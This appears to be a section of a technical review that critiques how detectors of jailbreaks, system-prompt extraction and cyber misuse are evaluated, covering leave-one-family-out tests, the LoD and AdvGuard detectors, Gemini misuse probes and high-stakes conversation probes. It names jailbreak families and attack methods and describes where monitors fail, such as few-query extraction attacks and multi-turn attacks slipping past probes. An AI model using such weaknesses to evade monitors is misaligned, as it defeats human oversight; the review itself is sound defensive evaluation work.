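Three studies from 2025 and 2026 report that a detector caught most or nearly all attacks from families held out of its training. One tested classifiers on text jailbreaks, another tested a detector for models that read images and text, and the third tested a detector of attempts to extract an application's hidden instructions. If their results hold for new attacks in general, the failures described in the earlier sections come from particular detectors and training sets, and better ones could avoid them.

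### How leave-one-family-out testing works

The evaluator starts with attacks sorted into families by method, then does the following:

1. Remove every example of one family from the training and validation data, including reworded copies.
2. Set aside benign examples for testing, preferably from a source that the training data does not use.
3. Select features and train the detector on what remains.
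4. Choose the threshold on benign validation data, without looking at the held-out family.
5. Measure the detection rate on the held-out family and the false-alarm rate on the benign test examples.
6. Put the family back, remove the next one and start again from step 1.

The detection rate for a held-out family needs to be compared with the rate on the same test prompts when other examples of the family are in training. If the detector catches 92% in the first case and 98% in the second, holding the family out lowers detection by six percentage points. Unlike the time-ordered malware tests, this procedure ignores the order in which people invented the attacks, so a detector may learn from successors of the attack it is tested on.

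The strength of the evidence for a claim about new attack families depends on how many families a study tests, and a study with thousands of test prompts may include only a few. If four families are sampled at random, a detector that passes on only 47% of all families still has about a 5% chance of passing on all four (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05). The folds are also not independent, because they share most of their training data. If they also share benign test examples, an easy benign set improves the results of every fold.

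### Five types of text jailbreak

Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks*, combined 1,483 jailbreaks with 13,735 ordinary prompts. Their best detector was BERT, a 110-million-parameter language model that they fine-tuned to tell the two apart. On random splits, it had an AUC of 0.997 and detected 98.3% of jailbreaks. They then held out each of five jailbreak types in turn.

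| Held-out type | Group | Labelled examples | AUC | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character role play | Pretending | 112 | 0.99 | 96% |
| Superior model | Privilege escalation | 38 | 1.00 | 100% |
| Sudo mode | Privilege escalation | 22 | 1.00 | 100% |
| Simulated jailbreaking | Privilege escalation | 34 | 0.99 | 96% |
| Ethical appeal | Ethical appeal | 10 | 0.99 | 92% |

Hawkins and colleagues report accuracies of 0.99 or higher for these tests but no false-alarm rate. If the test sets kept the original mix of one jailbreak to about nine ordinary prompts, the false-alarm rate was about 1% or less. The ordinary prompts come from the same collection as 95% of the jailbreaks, so the detector could not simply learn to recognise the source, as it could in the experiments by Wang and colleagues.

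However, the types are fairly similar. When the researchers held out "sudo mode", in which the user claims to unlock unrestricted access, they kept the other two types of privilege escalation, "superior model" and "simulated jailbreaking", in training. The paper describes those two in identical words. Holding out all three together would have been a stricter test. Fomin's probes, for example, did far worse on AdvBench and HarmBench when he held out both together.

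Some examples of a held-out type may also have stayed in the training data. Most jailbreaks had no type label, so the researchers trained classifiers to assign one. These were more than 80% accurate for every type, but a classifier can be that accurate and still miss most examples of a rare type. If 5% of jailbreaks are ethical appeals, a classifier that never assigns this label would be 95% accurate and would leave every unlabelled ethical appeal in the training data.

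Near-copies of training prompts may also have leaked into the test set. The researchers created variants of prompts by translating them into Spanish and back, then replacing words with synonyms. If the classifiers assigned a prompt and its variant to different types, one could end up in the training set and the other in the test set.

Ethical appeals, which give the model a moral reason to break its rules, are the most distinct of the five types, and the detector missed 8% of them. Hawkins and colleagues conclude that a jailbreak is harder to detect the more its strategy differs from the others. Their conclusion may well be true, but it rests on one type, and they do not report how many prompts of that type they tested. There could have been as few as 12, since one miss in 12 rounds to 8%.

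They dropped the remaining types for lack of examples. These include all six types in a group called attention shifting, which disguises a request as something else, such as a translation or a program to run. This group may differ from the others at least as much as ethical appeals do, and leaving it out probably raises the average.

The detector may have transferred to the held-out types because all types share some vocabulary. A classifier based on word frequencies detected 95.7% of jailbreaks on random splits, and jailbreaks mentioned OpenAI and its policies more often than ordinary prompts did. Such words help detection as long as attackers keep using them. The researchers did not test the word-frequency classifier on the held-out types.

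### Six attacks on vision-language models

A vision-language model accepts images along with text, so an attacker can hide part of a request in a picture. Liang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Detect Unseen Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models*, built a detector called LoD (Learning to Detect) for such models. They trained it on no jailbreaks at all, which is stricter than holding out one family at a time. It works as follows:

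1. At each layer of the model, train a linear probe to separate safe questions from plainly harmful ones, using 100 pairs.
2. Keep the layers whose probes are at least 90% accurate on validation data. Each input then has a list of probabilities, one per layer.
3. Train an autoencoder on the lists from 320 safe inputs. This network compresses a list and tries to rebuild it.
4. Flag an input if the squared difference between its list and the rebuilt one exceeds a threshold.

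The autoencoder reconstructs familiar patterns well and unfamiliar ones poorly. Liang and colleagues expected a jailbreak to leave traces of harmfulness in the model's middle layers even when the model ultimately answers as if the request were safe.

The LoD evaluation used three models, six attacks and 400 benign inputs from MM-Vet2, a set of varied questions about images. The table gives the AUC, followed by the detection rate at a 1% false-alarm rate.

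| Attack | LLaVA | Qwen2.5-VL | CogVLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| FC-Attack (request drawn as a flowchart) | 0.990; 48% | 1.000; 100% | 0.990; 71% |
| JOOD (input altered into an unfamiliar form) | 0.967; 44% | 0.989; 82% | 0.968; 77% |
| HADES (harmful content moved into an image) | 0.999; 98% | 0.999; 98% | 0.998; 100% |
| MML (mirrored text and scrambled words) | 0.965; 0% | 0.925; 0% | 0.880; 0% |
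| VAJM (image altered by optimisation) | 0.996; 80% | 1.000; 100% | 0.994; 94% |
| UMK (image and text prefix both optimised) | 0.976; 22% | 0.989; 79% | 0.992; 90% |
| Mean | 0.982; 49% | 0.984; 76% | 0.971; 72% |

On Qwen2.5-VL, at a strict threshold, LoD caught at least 79% of the attempts from each of five attacks absent from its training data. The results are fairly stable. With larger test sets, including more than 2,300 MML attacks, the mean AUC changed by no more than 0.001 on any model. When Liang and colleagues took the harmful training questions from HarmBench instead of AdvBench, the mean AUC was 0.984 or 0.985 on each of the three models.

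For MML, as for the template family in *Beyond AUROC*, the AUC is high but almost no attacks are detected at a strict threshold. At a looser threshold, set to flag about 10% of benign inputs, LoD's F1 scores imply that it caught roughly 90% or more of MML attacks. One harmless request to write code that reproduces a figure scored higher than an MML attack about breaking into someone's digital assistant.

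The AUC depends heavily on the benign examples. An earlier version of the paper, *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025), tested five of the attacks against two benign sets. The mean AUC was 0.9999 on every model with questions from SEED-Bench, but between 0.968 and 0.982 with MM-Vet2. So on LLaVA, a benign input outscored an attack in about one comparison in 50 with MM-Vet2, compared with one in 10,000 with SEED-Bench. The later version uses MM-Vet2, the harder set, for its main results, which makes them more credible.

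Even MM-Vet2 may be easy to tell from attacks. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025) describes a detector that used general-purpose features from a separate model and measured only how far an input was from benign MM-Vet2 examples. It reached an AUC of 0.977 against three other collections of attacks. A detector can therefore come close to LoD's AUC by measuring distance from a benign set, without any specific information about harm. Another detector trained only on benign data, JailDAM, fell from an AUC of 0.913 in its original test to 0.706 when the test included unfamiliar benign data such as questions about medical images.

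Liang and colleagues checked for this weakness using exam questions in art, computer science and mathematics. The average scores were close to those for MM-Vet2 and well below those for the attacks, which is good evidence that LoD does not flag every unfamiliar topic. But they report only averages, not the share of questions that scored above the threshold. The exam questions are also not hard negatives, so they are an easier test than a harmless question about a photograph of a weapon would be.

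The other possible sources of inflation matter less here. The training data contains no jailbreaks, so no test jailbreak can have a near-copy in it. The harmful training questions come from a different dataset than the test questions, although they may cover the same subjects. The classes were about equal in size, and class balance does not affect the AUC or the detection rate at a fixed false-alarm rate. But all six attacks share the same benign test inputs, and five use harmful questions from the same dataset, so the six results are not independent.

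### Four methods of extracting system prompts

A system prompt is the hidden instructions that a developer gives a language model, such as what role to play and what to refuse. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) introduces AdvGuard, a system for detecting users who try to extract these instructions over many queries.

AdvGuard first checks each query on its own, then links it to the most similar earlier query in the session if the two are similar enough. An attacker who keeps rewording the same request creates a growing group of linked queries. A statistical test picks out unusually large groups, and a neural network classifies each as an attack or harmless. The network receives the strengths of the links and how they connect, but not the text of the queries.

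For the leave-one-family-out test, Nayan and colleagues used groups of linked queries from four attack methods. In each round they trained on about 8,000 groups and tested on about 2,000, half of them benign. AdvGuard detected 99.90% of the PLeak groups and 100% of the groups from the other three methods, for a mean of 99.98%. It raised no false alarms.

These figures are better than AdvGuard's results on ordinary mixed streams of queries, where one query in ten belonged to an attack. There it detected 91.1% to 100% of attack queries from the same four methods, with false-alarm rates of up to 3.4%. In a test that mixed all four methods with real WildChat conversations, the false-alarm rate was also 3.4%, and about a quarter of the alarms were false. Attacks from unseen families should be harder to detect, so the groups in the leave-one-family-out test were probably easier to classify. Nayan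 and colleagues do not say whether that test's benign groups included long conversations, in which people also return repeatedly to the same subject.

No false alarms among about 1,000 benign groups is consistent with a true rate of up to 0.3%. The test set was balanced, but if only one group in a thousand were an attack in practice, a false-alarm rate of 0.3% would make three out of four alarms false. The 0.3% limit also assumes that the groups are independent, which they would not be if they were built from overlapping sets of queries.

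The four families may also produce similar inputs to the network. Their wording differs, but the network's input doesn't include wording, and all four methods can produce many similar queries. This design is a sensible way to catch new attacks, because any that rely on repeated rewording should leave the same traces, though an attack that needs only a few queries would not. AdvGuard applies the network only once a group has 30 queries. In one experiment, lowering that minimum to 10 reduced the detection rate from 98% to 62%.

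Nayan and colleagues also tested AdvGuard against two programs that revise their queries after each answer, including refusals. The programs recovered the exact system prompt in 73% to 95% of cases without a defence and in at most 1% with AdvGuard. However, neither program was designed to avoid forming groups of similar queries.

AdvGuard performed worse on attacks with a different aim. It detected 93.7% of jailbreaks but had a false-alarm rate of 10.1%. These figures need checking, because another detector, PromptGuard, had a false-alarm rate of 99% on the same test but never more than 13% on the mixed streams.

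### Measuring how far a family is from the training data

None of the three studies measures how different the held-out families are from those in training. Researchers often judge this by eye, and their judgement can be a poor guide to which attacks a detector will catch. Biswas treated a set of jailbreaks as close to the training data of released detectors, and hidden instructions as further from it. Yet the detectors missed more than half of the direct injections, even though these came from the dataset used to set the thresholds. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* calls attacks spread over several turns a near case, but its two detectors failed on them until training included 5 to 10 examples.

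To measure distance, evaluators can turn each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that a language model computes so that similar texts get similar lists. AdvGuard compares queries by cosine similarity, which evaluators could also use for families:

similarity(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Here a · b is the sum of the products of numbers in the same position in each list, and ‖a‖ is the length of a, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The similarity is 1 for lists that point in the same direction and 0 for lists at right angles.

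For each attack in a held-out family, the evaluator measures its similarity to the closest training attack, then averages these scores over the family. The evaluator compares this average with the same average for new attacks from known families and for benign prompts. Suppose those two averages are 0.85 and 0.40. A held-out family at 0.80 is only 11% of the way from known attacks to benign prompts, so detecting it shows little about whether the detector can catch unfamiliar attacks. Detecting a family at 0.45, which is 89% of the way, shows more.

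Evaluators can also compare whole families by dividing the distance between their centres by their average spread:

R = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖ / [½(σ₁ + σ₂)]

R is the distance between the centres (μ) of two families divided by the mean of their spreads (σ), where a family's spread is the average distance of its members from its centre. The paper on contrastive scoring uses this ratio to compare benign and malicious prompts. If two centres are 6 units apart and the spreads are 2 and 4, R is 2. If the centres are only 1.5 units apart with the same spreads, R is 0.5 and the families overlap heavily. The smallest R between the held-out family and any training family matters most, because one similar family in training may be enough for the detector to catch the held-out one.

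Both measures can reflect an attack's subject as well as its method, so two attacks may look far apart because one asks about weapons and the other about fraud. Evaluators can avoid this by applying every method to the same list of harmful requests. The measures also depend on the embedding. Two extraction methods can be far apart in wording but close in the features that AdvGuard uses. Evaluators should therefore report the distance in wording, to show how new the attack is, and the distance in AdvGuard's features, to help explain why the detector caught it.

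The same similarities can reveal near-copies. Removing exact duplicates is not enough for a family like the template attacks in *Beyond AUROC*, where every prompt contains the same request.

### What would show real transfer

A convincing result would be a high detection rate on a family far from every training family, tested against hard negatives, at a false-alarm rate of 1% or less. LoD comes closest, because all six attacks were new to it, the benign test set was the harder of the two available, and Liang and colleagues report detection at a 1% false-alarm rate. AdvGuard has the highest figures, but its benign test groups were probably easy, and its attack families may be close together in the features it uses. The BERT detector's 92% on ethical appeals is promising but may be based on only a dozen prompts.

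LoD has not yet been tested on harmless questions with alarming content, and its results depend on the model it protects. At the 1% rate, it caught 76% of attacks on Qwen2.5-VL but 49% on LLaVA, and it caught no MML attacks on any of the three models.

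## Monitors built for deployment: cyber misuse and high-stakes conversations

A detector in a public product constantly receives harmless requests with alarming content, such as a student's question about how a famous hack worked. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind had to deal with such requests when they built probes to detect cyber misuse of Gemini. They tested the probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and their January 2026 paper reports that the findings informed the probes now running in user-facing versions of Gemini. In 2025, a group at the research programme LASR Labs had built probes to detect a broader category, conversations in which a mistake could cause serious harm. Both groups tested on data unlike their training data, but the LASR Labs group also removed ambiguous conversations from its test sets.

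### What went into training, validation and test

The table shows where Kramár and colleagues planned to use the main kinds of data. No prompt appears in more than one of the three sets.

| Kind of data | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short requests | yes | yes | yes |
| Short hard negatives | yes | no | yes |
| Multi-turn hard negatives | yes | no | yes |
| Ordinary requests in very long inputs | no | no | yes |
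| Short attacks | yes | yes | yes |
| Multi-turn attacks | yes | no | yes |
| Attacks in very long inputs | no | no | yes |
| Existing jailbreaks | no | no | yes |

In a multi-turn attack, the user begins with harmless or vague questions about security and becomes openly malicious several messages later. The researchers made the long inputs, which run up to about a million tokens, by combining a short request with code from public repositories. They excluded 1,711 of 2,147 long attacks from the test because the request inside also appeared in the training data.

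The ordinary requests also differ between the sets. The training requests come from one Google product, and the validation and test requests come from another. None of the validation requests are about coding, but all of the test requests are. Because coding requests resemble cyber requests more than small talk does, the test set is a fairly strict test for false alarms.

Because the validation data differ from the test data, the test can reveal the sort of threshold error that Tehabsim and colleagues found when they moved from curated prompts to real ones.

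Kramár and colleagues set the threshold by minimising a weighted average of the validation error rates. False alarms on ordinary requests have a weight of 50, each miss rate has a weight of 5, and false alarms on hard negatives would have a weight of 2. Ordinary requests count most because they make up nearly all traffic. The researchers first gave misses a weight of 1, but raised it because the probes missed too many attacks. For the probe they eventually selected, the change increased false alarms on ordinary short requests from 0.2% to 0.7% and lowered the share of short attacks missed from 17% to 9%.

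The paper's tables are inconsistent about parts of this design. One table lists validation examples for multi-turn attacks, long inputs and jailbreaks, all of which should be absent from validation. If these examples were used to set the threshold, the test differed less from validation than it appears. The training data list has 1,928 short attacks, 1,206 ordinary requests, only 41 multi-turn attacks and no separate entry for hard negatives.

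### Hard negatives in practice

The short hard negatives, which security experts chose and labelled, include questions about past break-ins and requests to check code for weaknesses. The multi-turn ones are synthetic conversations that develop like an attack but never become malicious.

Including hard negatives changes which probes look good. One linear probe kept a running average of its token scores, giving recent tokens more weight, and used the highest average as its score. It missed 5% of multi-turn attacks and flagged 1% of ordinary short requests. But it also flagged 75% of the multi-turn hard negatives, so it was probably responding to talk about hacking more than to intention to hack. A test on short requests without hard negatives would not have shown this.

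The hard-negative results are imprecise. Every published false-alarm rate for the multi-turn set is a multiple of 1/61, so the set probably contains 61 conversations. The selected probe flagged 11.5% of them, with a 95% confidence interval of about 6% to 22%.

Results on hard negatives from one source may also fail to predict results on those from another. In an experiment in *PIDS-Bench* (2026), 419 curated hard negatives were added to the training data of two prompt-injection detectors. The benefit did not carry over to harmless prompts from outside sources, and the detectors' F1 on shifted data fell by 1.3 and 2.7 points. The Gemini hard negatives for training and testing appear to have the same origin, so false alarms on other people's security questions could be more common than in the test.

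### Long inputs, conversations and jailbreaks

The table compares four probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which received a written instruction to classify each input.

| Test data | Linear probe | Attention probe | Attention probe trained on long inputs too | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **False alarms** | | | | | |
| Ordinary short requests | 1.1% | 0.3% | 0.6% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
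| Short hard negatives | 11.4% | 10.1% | 7.0% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Multi-turn hard negatives | 8.2% | 3.3% | 4.9% | 11.5% | 19.7% |
| Ordinary long inputs | 0.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| **Missed attacks** | | | | | |
| Short attacks | 13.7% | 10.0% | 9.4% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Long attacks | 99.1% | 87.9% | 1.3% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Multi-turn attacks | 63.3% | 35.9% | 29.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Existing jailbreaks | 70.5% | 2.4% | 3.3% | 2.4% | 8.7% |

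The linear probe fails on long attacks because it averages over all tokens, and a hundred suspicious tokens barely change the average of 900,000. An attention probe learns which tokens to weight more heavily in its average. But the weights must sum to 1, so with enough harmless tokens the suspicious ones still get only a small share of the weight. The selected probe computes a weighted average within every window of ten tokens and uses the highest result.

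Taking the highest result creates the opposite problem. Suppose each window in a harmless input has a one-in-a-million chance of exceeding the threshold, independently of the others. With 900,000 windows, the chance of a false alarm is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^900,000 ≈ 59%

One probe that uses the highest token scores caught every long attack but also flagged 82% of ordinary long inputs. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) applies the same formula to AI agents. If a monitor has ten independent chances to raise an alarm during a harmless task, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, it will flag about 40% of harmless tasks.

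Kramár and colleagues found two ways to fix the attention probe's failure on long attacks. Training on long inputs cut the share missed from 88% to 1%, but made training 22 times as expensive. Changing the architecture helped nearly as much, since the selected probe missed 3% after training on short inputs alone. A separate threshold for long inputs might also have helped, because the original attention probe flagged no ordinary long inputs, which suggests that it gave long inputs low scores in general.

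Neither change helped as much with multi-turn attacks, and the selected probe still missed 26% of them. Kramár and colleagues conclude that a probe needs both a suitable architecture and varied training data. Their evidence on training data comes mainly from the experiment with long inputs. They do not compare probes trained with and without multi-turn conversations, and 41 multi-turn attacks may be too few.

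The researchers created jailbreak prompts by applying published jailbreak methods to the short attacks in the test set. The training data contained no such jailbreaks, yet the selected probe missed fewer of them than of the plain short attacks. Some jailbreak methods add odd text to a request, which may itself raise the probe's score. Adaptive attacks remained a problem for every detection method the researchers tested.

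If one short request in 10,000 is an attack, the selected probe would raise about 700 false alarms for every nine attacks it caught.

### Training 100 seeds and keeping one

Kramár and colleagues trained each probe 100 times with different random seeds and kept the version with the lowest validation error. This is a sound use of validation data because the test data did not affect which version they kept.

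Seed selection had a small effect. Compared with the median seed, the chosen seed lowered the weighted test error by 0.8 percentage points on average across architectures. The median reduction was 0.3 points, and for one architecture the chosen seed did slightly worse than the median seed. By comparison, replacing the linear probe with the best architecture lowered the error by nearly four points.

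The seed with the lowest test error was often much better than the one chosen on validation data. For one architecture, their test errors were 1.8% and 3.5%, respectively. Reporting the 1.8% would repeat the mistake of picking the lowest of many test errors. Kramár and colleagues suggest that a better mix of validation data might help them choose better seeds. But if they added long inputs and jailbreaks to the validation data, the test would no longer measure how well the whole procedure works on kinds of data it has not used.

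The choice of architecture was less strict, because the researchers picked their final probe after comparing test results. Another leading design came from an automated search whose validation data included some long inputs, although the final probe was not trained on them. The ranking of the leading designs is uncertain, since the final probe outperformed the automated design in 51% of simulated repeats of the seed selection.

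The paper reports a weighted test error of 2.64% for the selected probe and 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. But applying the stated weights to the published error rates gives about 4.2% for the selected probe, so the separate rates are a safer guide than the weighted figure.

### Sending uncertain cases to a language model

Gemini 2.5 Flash missed half as many multi-turn attacks as the selected probe, but running it on every request is expensive. A cascade runs the cheap probe on everything and uses two thresholds to decide what happens next:

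- If the score is at or below the lower threshold, the system treats the request as benign.
- If it is at or above the upper threshold, the system treats it as malicious.
- If it is in between, the language model decides.

A cascade, in which a probe passes the requests it is uncertain about to a language model, can make fewer mistakes than either part alone. Suppose the probe is certain about 900 of 1,000 requests. On its own, it gets 9 of those 900 and 40 of the other 100 wrong, for a total of 49 mistakes. The language model on its own gets 30 of the 900 and 20 of the 100 wrong, for a total of 50. The cascade makes 9 + 20 = 29 mistakes.

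Kramár and colleagues found that a cascade with Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower test error than Flash alone and cost about one fiftieth as much. Error was lowest when the cascade sent a small share of requests to Flash. They report this share as 8% in one place and about 3% in another. The confidence intervals mostly overlap, so the improvement in accuracy is less certain than the cost saving.

The paper is also inconsistent about how the researchers chose the cascade's thresholds. It says they set them on validation data, but also that the plotted results come from trying thresholds and reading off the test error. The researchers consider this use of the test error harmless because they vary only one quantity. The resulting bias is probably small, but the difference in error between the cascade and Flash is also small, so the bias could affect the comparison.

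A cascade cannot recover an attack that the probe confidently scores as benign, because the probe never passes it to the language model. The prompt-injection detectors that Biswas studied gave most missed attacks scores near zero, so adding a language model after them would help little unless the lower threshold were extremely low. The cost of running a cascade may also differ between deployment and the test, because live traffic contains far fewer attacks and hard negatives.

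### High-stakes conversations

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, Alex McKenzie, Urja Pawar and colleagues define a conversation as high-stakes if its text suggests that significant harm could result. A request for medical advice can qualify, so many high-stakes conversations are not malicious. But the paper's probes work the same way as misuse detectors and present the same testing problems.

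GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, wrote about 8,000 training examples. When the researchers asked it directly for high-stakes and low-stakes messages, it relied too much on particular words. They then had it invent pairs of situations with similar people and topics. It wrote a message for each situation, using the same tone for both. The researchers also removed examples containing the most revealing words, such as "minor" or "trivial".

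They used six outside datasets for testing. The last column shows how often two of the researchers agreed on whether a conversation was high-stakes, based on about 20 conversations per dataset.

| Dataset | Content | Test conversations | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic HH-RLHF | Chats that include harmful requests | 2,984 | 80% |
| Aya Redteaming | Prompts meant to produce harmful answers | 1,513 | 58% |
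| ToolACE | Synthetic conversations with tool use | 734 | 79% |
| MT Samples | Medical reports | 604 | 85% |
| Mental Health | Social media posts | 540 | 85% |
| MTS Dialog | Conversations between doctors and patients | 86 | 78% |

An attention probe on Llama-3.3-70B had an AUC above 0.99 on new synthetic examples and a mean AUC of 0.916 on the six outside datasets. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the probe detected 43% of high-stakes conversations and the best language model detected 55%. McKenzie and colleagues therefore recommend using probes as a first filter, but not as the only monitor where false alarms affect users.

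Taking the highest average over a short window, which worked well for Gemini, was one of the weaker methods here. The researchers think the stakes often depend on the whole conversation. Their test conversations are also short, averaging 23 to 804 tokens depending on the dataset, so a few telling words are less likely to get lost among the rest.

In a summary of *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, the researchers report that adding 32 labelled examples from the same source as a test dataset raised the mean AUC from 0.91 to 0.94, and adding 256 raised it above 0.97. An operator who can label some real conversations should do so. Unlike the 0.916, however, the higher figures don't measure performance on unfamiliar sources.

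Gao later tested a monitor that combined activations with information from the visible text on the high-stakes benchmark. It had an AUC of 0.957, but detected only 64% of high-stakes conversations at a threshold fixed in advance for a 5% false-alarm rate, and 74% at one for 10%. Gao chose cautious thresholds, so that there was at most a 5% chance of exceeding the intended false-alarm rate on similar data. This requires enough independent benign examples. If the intended rate is α, the number m must satisfy

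(1 − α)^m ≤ 0.05

This method requires 59 examples for a 5% rate and 299 for a 1% rate. Half the conversations in each of McKenzie and colleagues' test sets are low-stakes, so MTS Dialog has only 43 low-stakes conversations and Mental Health has 270. Neither has enough to set a threshold for a 1% rate this way.

The equal split also affects the cascade that McKenzie and colleagues tested. The cascade takes the conversations whose probe scores are closest to the median, has a language model score them too, and averages the two scores. When half the conversations are high-stakes, the median lies between the classes, where the probe is least certain. If only one conversation in 100 were high-stakes, the median would be the score of a typical low-stakes conversation, and the cascade would send mostly easy cases to the language model. The researchers do not recommend this rule for a deployed system,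 though they give a different reason: an operator would use a high-stakes flag to start further checks, not as a final verdict.

### Removing ambiguous conversations

GPT-4o also supplied the labels by rating the stakes of each conversation from 1 to 10, along with its confidence in the rating. Ratings of 1 to 3 became "low-stakes" and ratings of 8 to 10 became "high-stakes". McKenzie and colleagues removed conversations from both the training and test data if the rating was 4 to 7 or the confidence was below 8 (one passage in their paper gives the limit as 6).

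The researchers do not report how many test conversations they discarded. They generally started with between 1,000 and 4,000 conversations per dataset, but readers can't work out that number from the final sizes because the researchers also dropped conversations to balance the two classes.

Discarding them probably raised the AUC, as removing unclear cases did in the calculation for selected test examples in the section on medical tests. A conversation that GPT-4o finds borderline is likely to be difficult for a probe trained on GPT-4o's labels. We can only illustrate the possible size of the effect. Suppose 30% of each class is ambiguous, and the AUC is 0.916 between clear conversations, 0.80 between a clear and an ambiguous one, and 0.60 between two ambiguous ones. The AUC for all conversations is then

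0.7² × 0.916 + 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.80 + 0.3² × 0.60 ≈ 0.84

McKenzie and colleagues say they filtered the data to get unambiguous labels, but they do not discuss how this affects the test score. They acknowledge that "high-stakes" is subjective and that the probe may have learned GPT-4o's interpretation of it. They also note that the probes did worse on conceptually ambiguous datasets, and they think real monitoring faces the same difficulty.

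They defend the labels by reporting that human annotators agreed with GPT-4o 87% of the time and with each other 78% of the time. The margins of error are about 9 and 14 points, so GPT-4o may not agree with people more often than people agree with each other. If the annotators' sample came from the filtered datasets, as the description suggests, it left out the conversations they would have been most likely to disagree about.

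There is a reasonable case for discarding ambiguous training examples, because some would have the wrong label and fitting the probe to them could make it worse. If discarding them is a mistake, a representative test will show it. McKenzie and colleagues did not compare probes trained with and without these examples, so it is unclear how much the filtering helped. It could even do harm if the probe never learns how to score ambiguous cases.

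The argument about wrong labels does not justify removing the same conversations from the test set, because the probe will have to score them in use. Researchers could instead have several people label these conversations and report the results separately from the results for clear cases. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* reuses the same training and test sets for its high-stakes experiments, so its scores also leave out these conversations. The study does limit its AUC to false-alarm rates from 0.1% to 10%, where an operator is more likely to set a threshold.

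Researchers can count how many ambiguous conversations a probe flags even without agreed labels. Suppose 30% of conversations are ambiguous, and the probe flags a fifth of them at a threshold with a 1% false-alarm rate on clear low-stakes conversations. For every 100 conversations, reviewers would then receive six ambiguous ones and fewer than one clear false alarm, so the published false-alarm rate would account for only a small part of their work.
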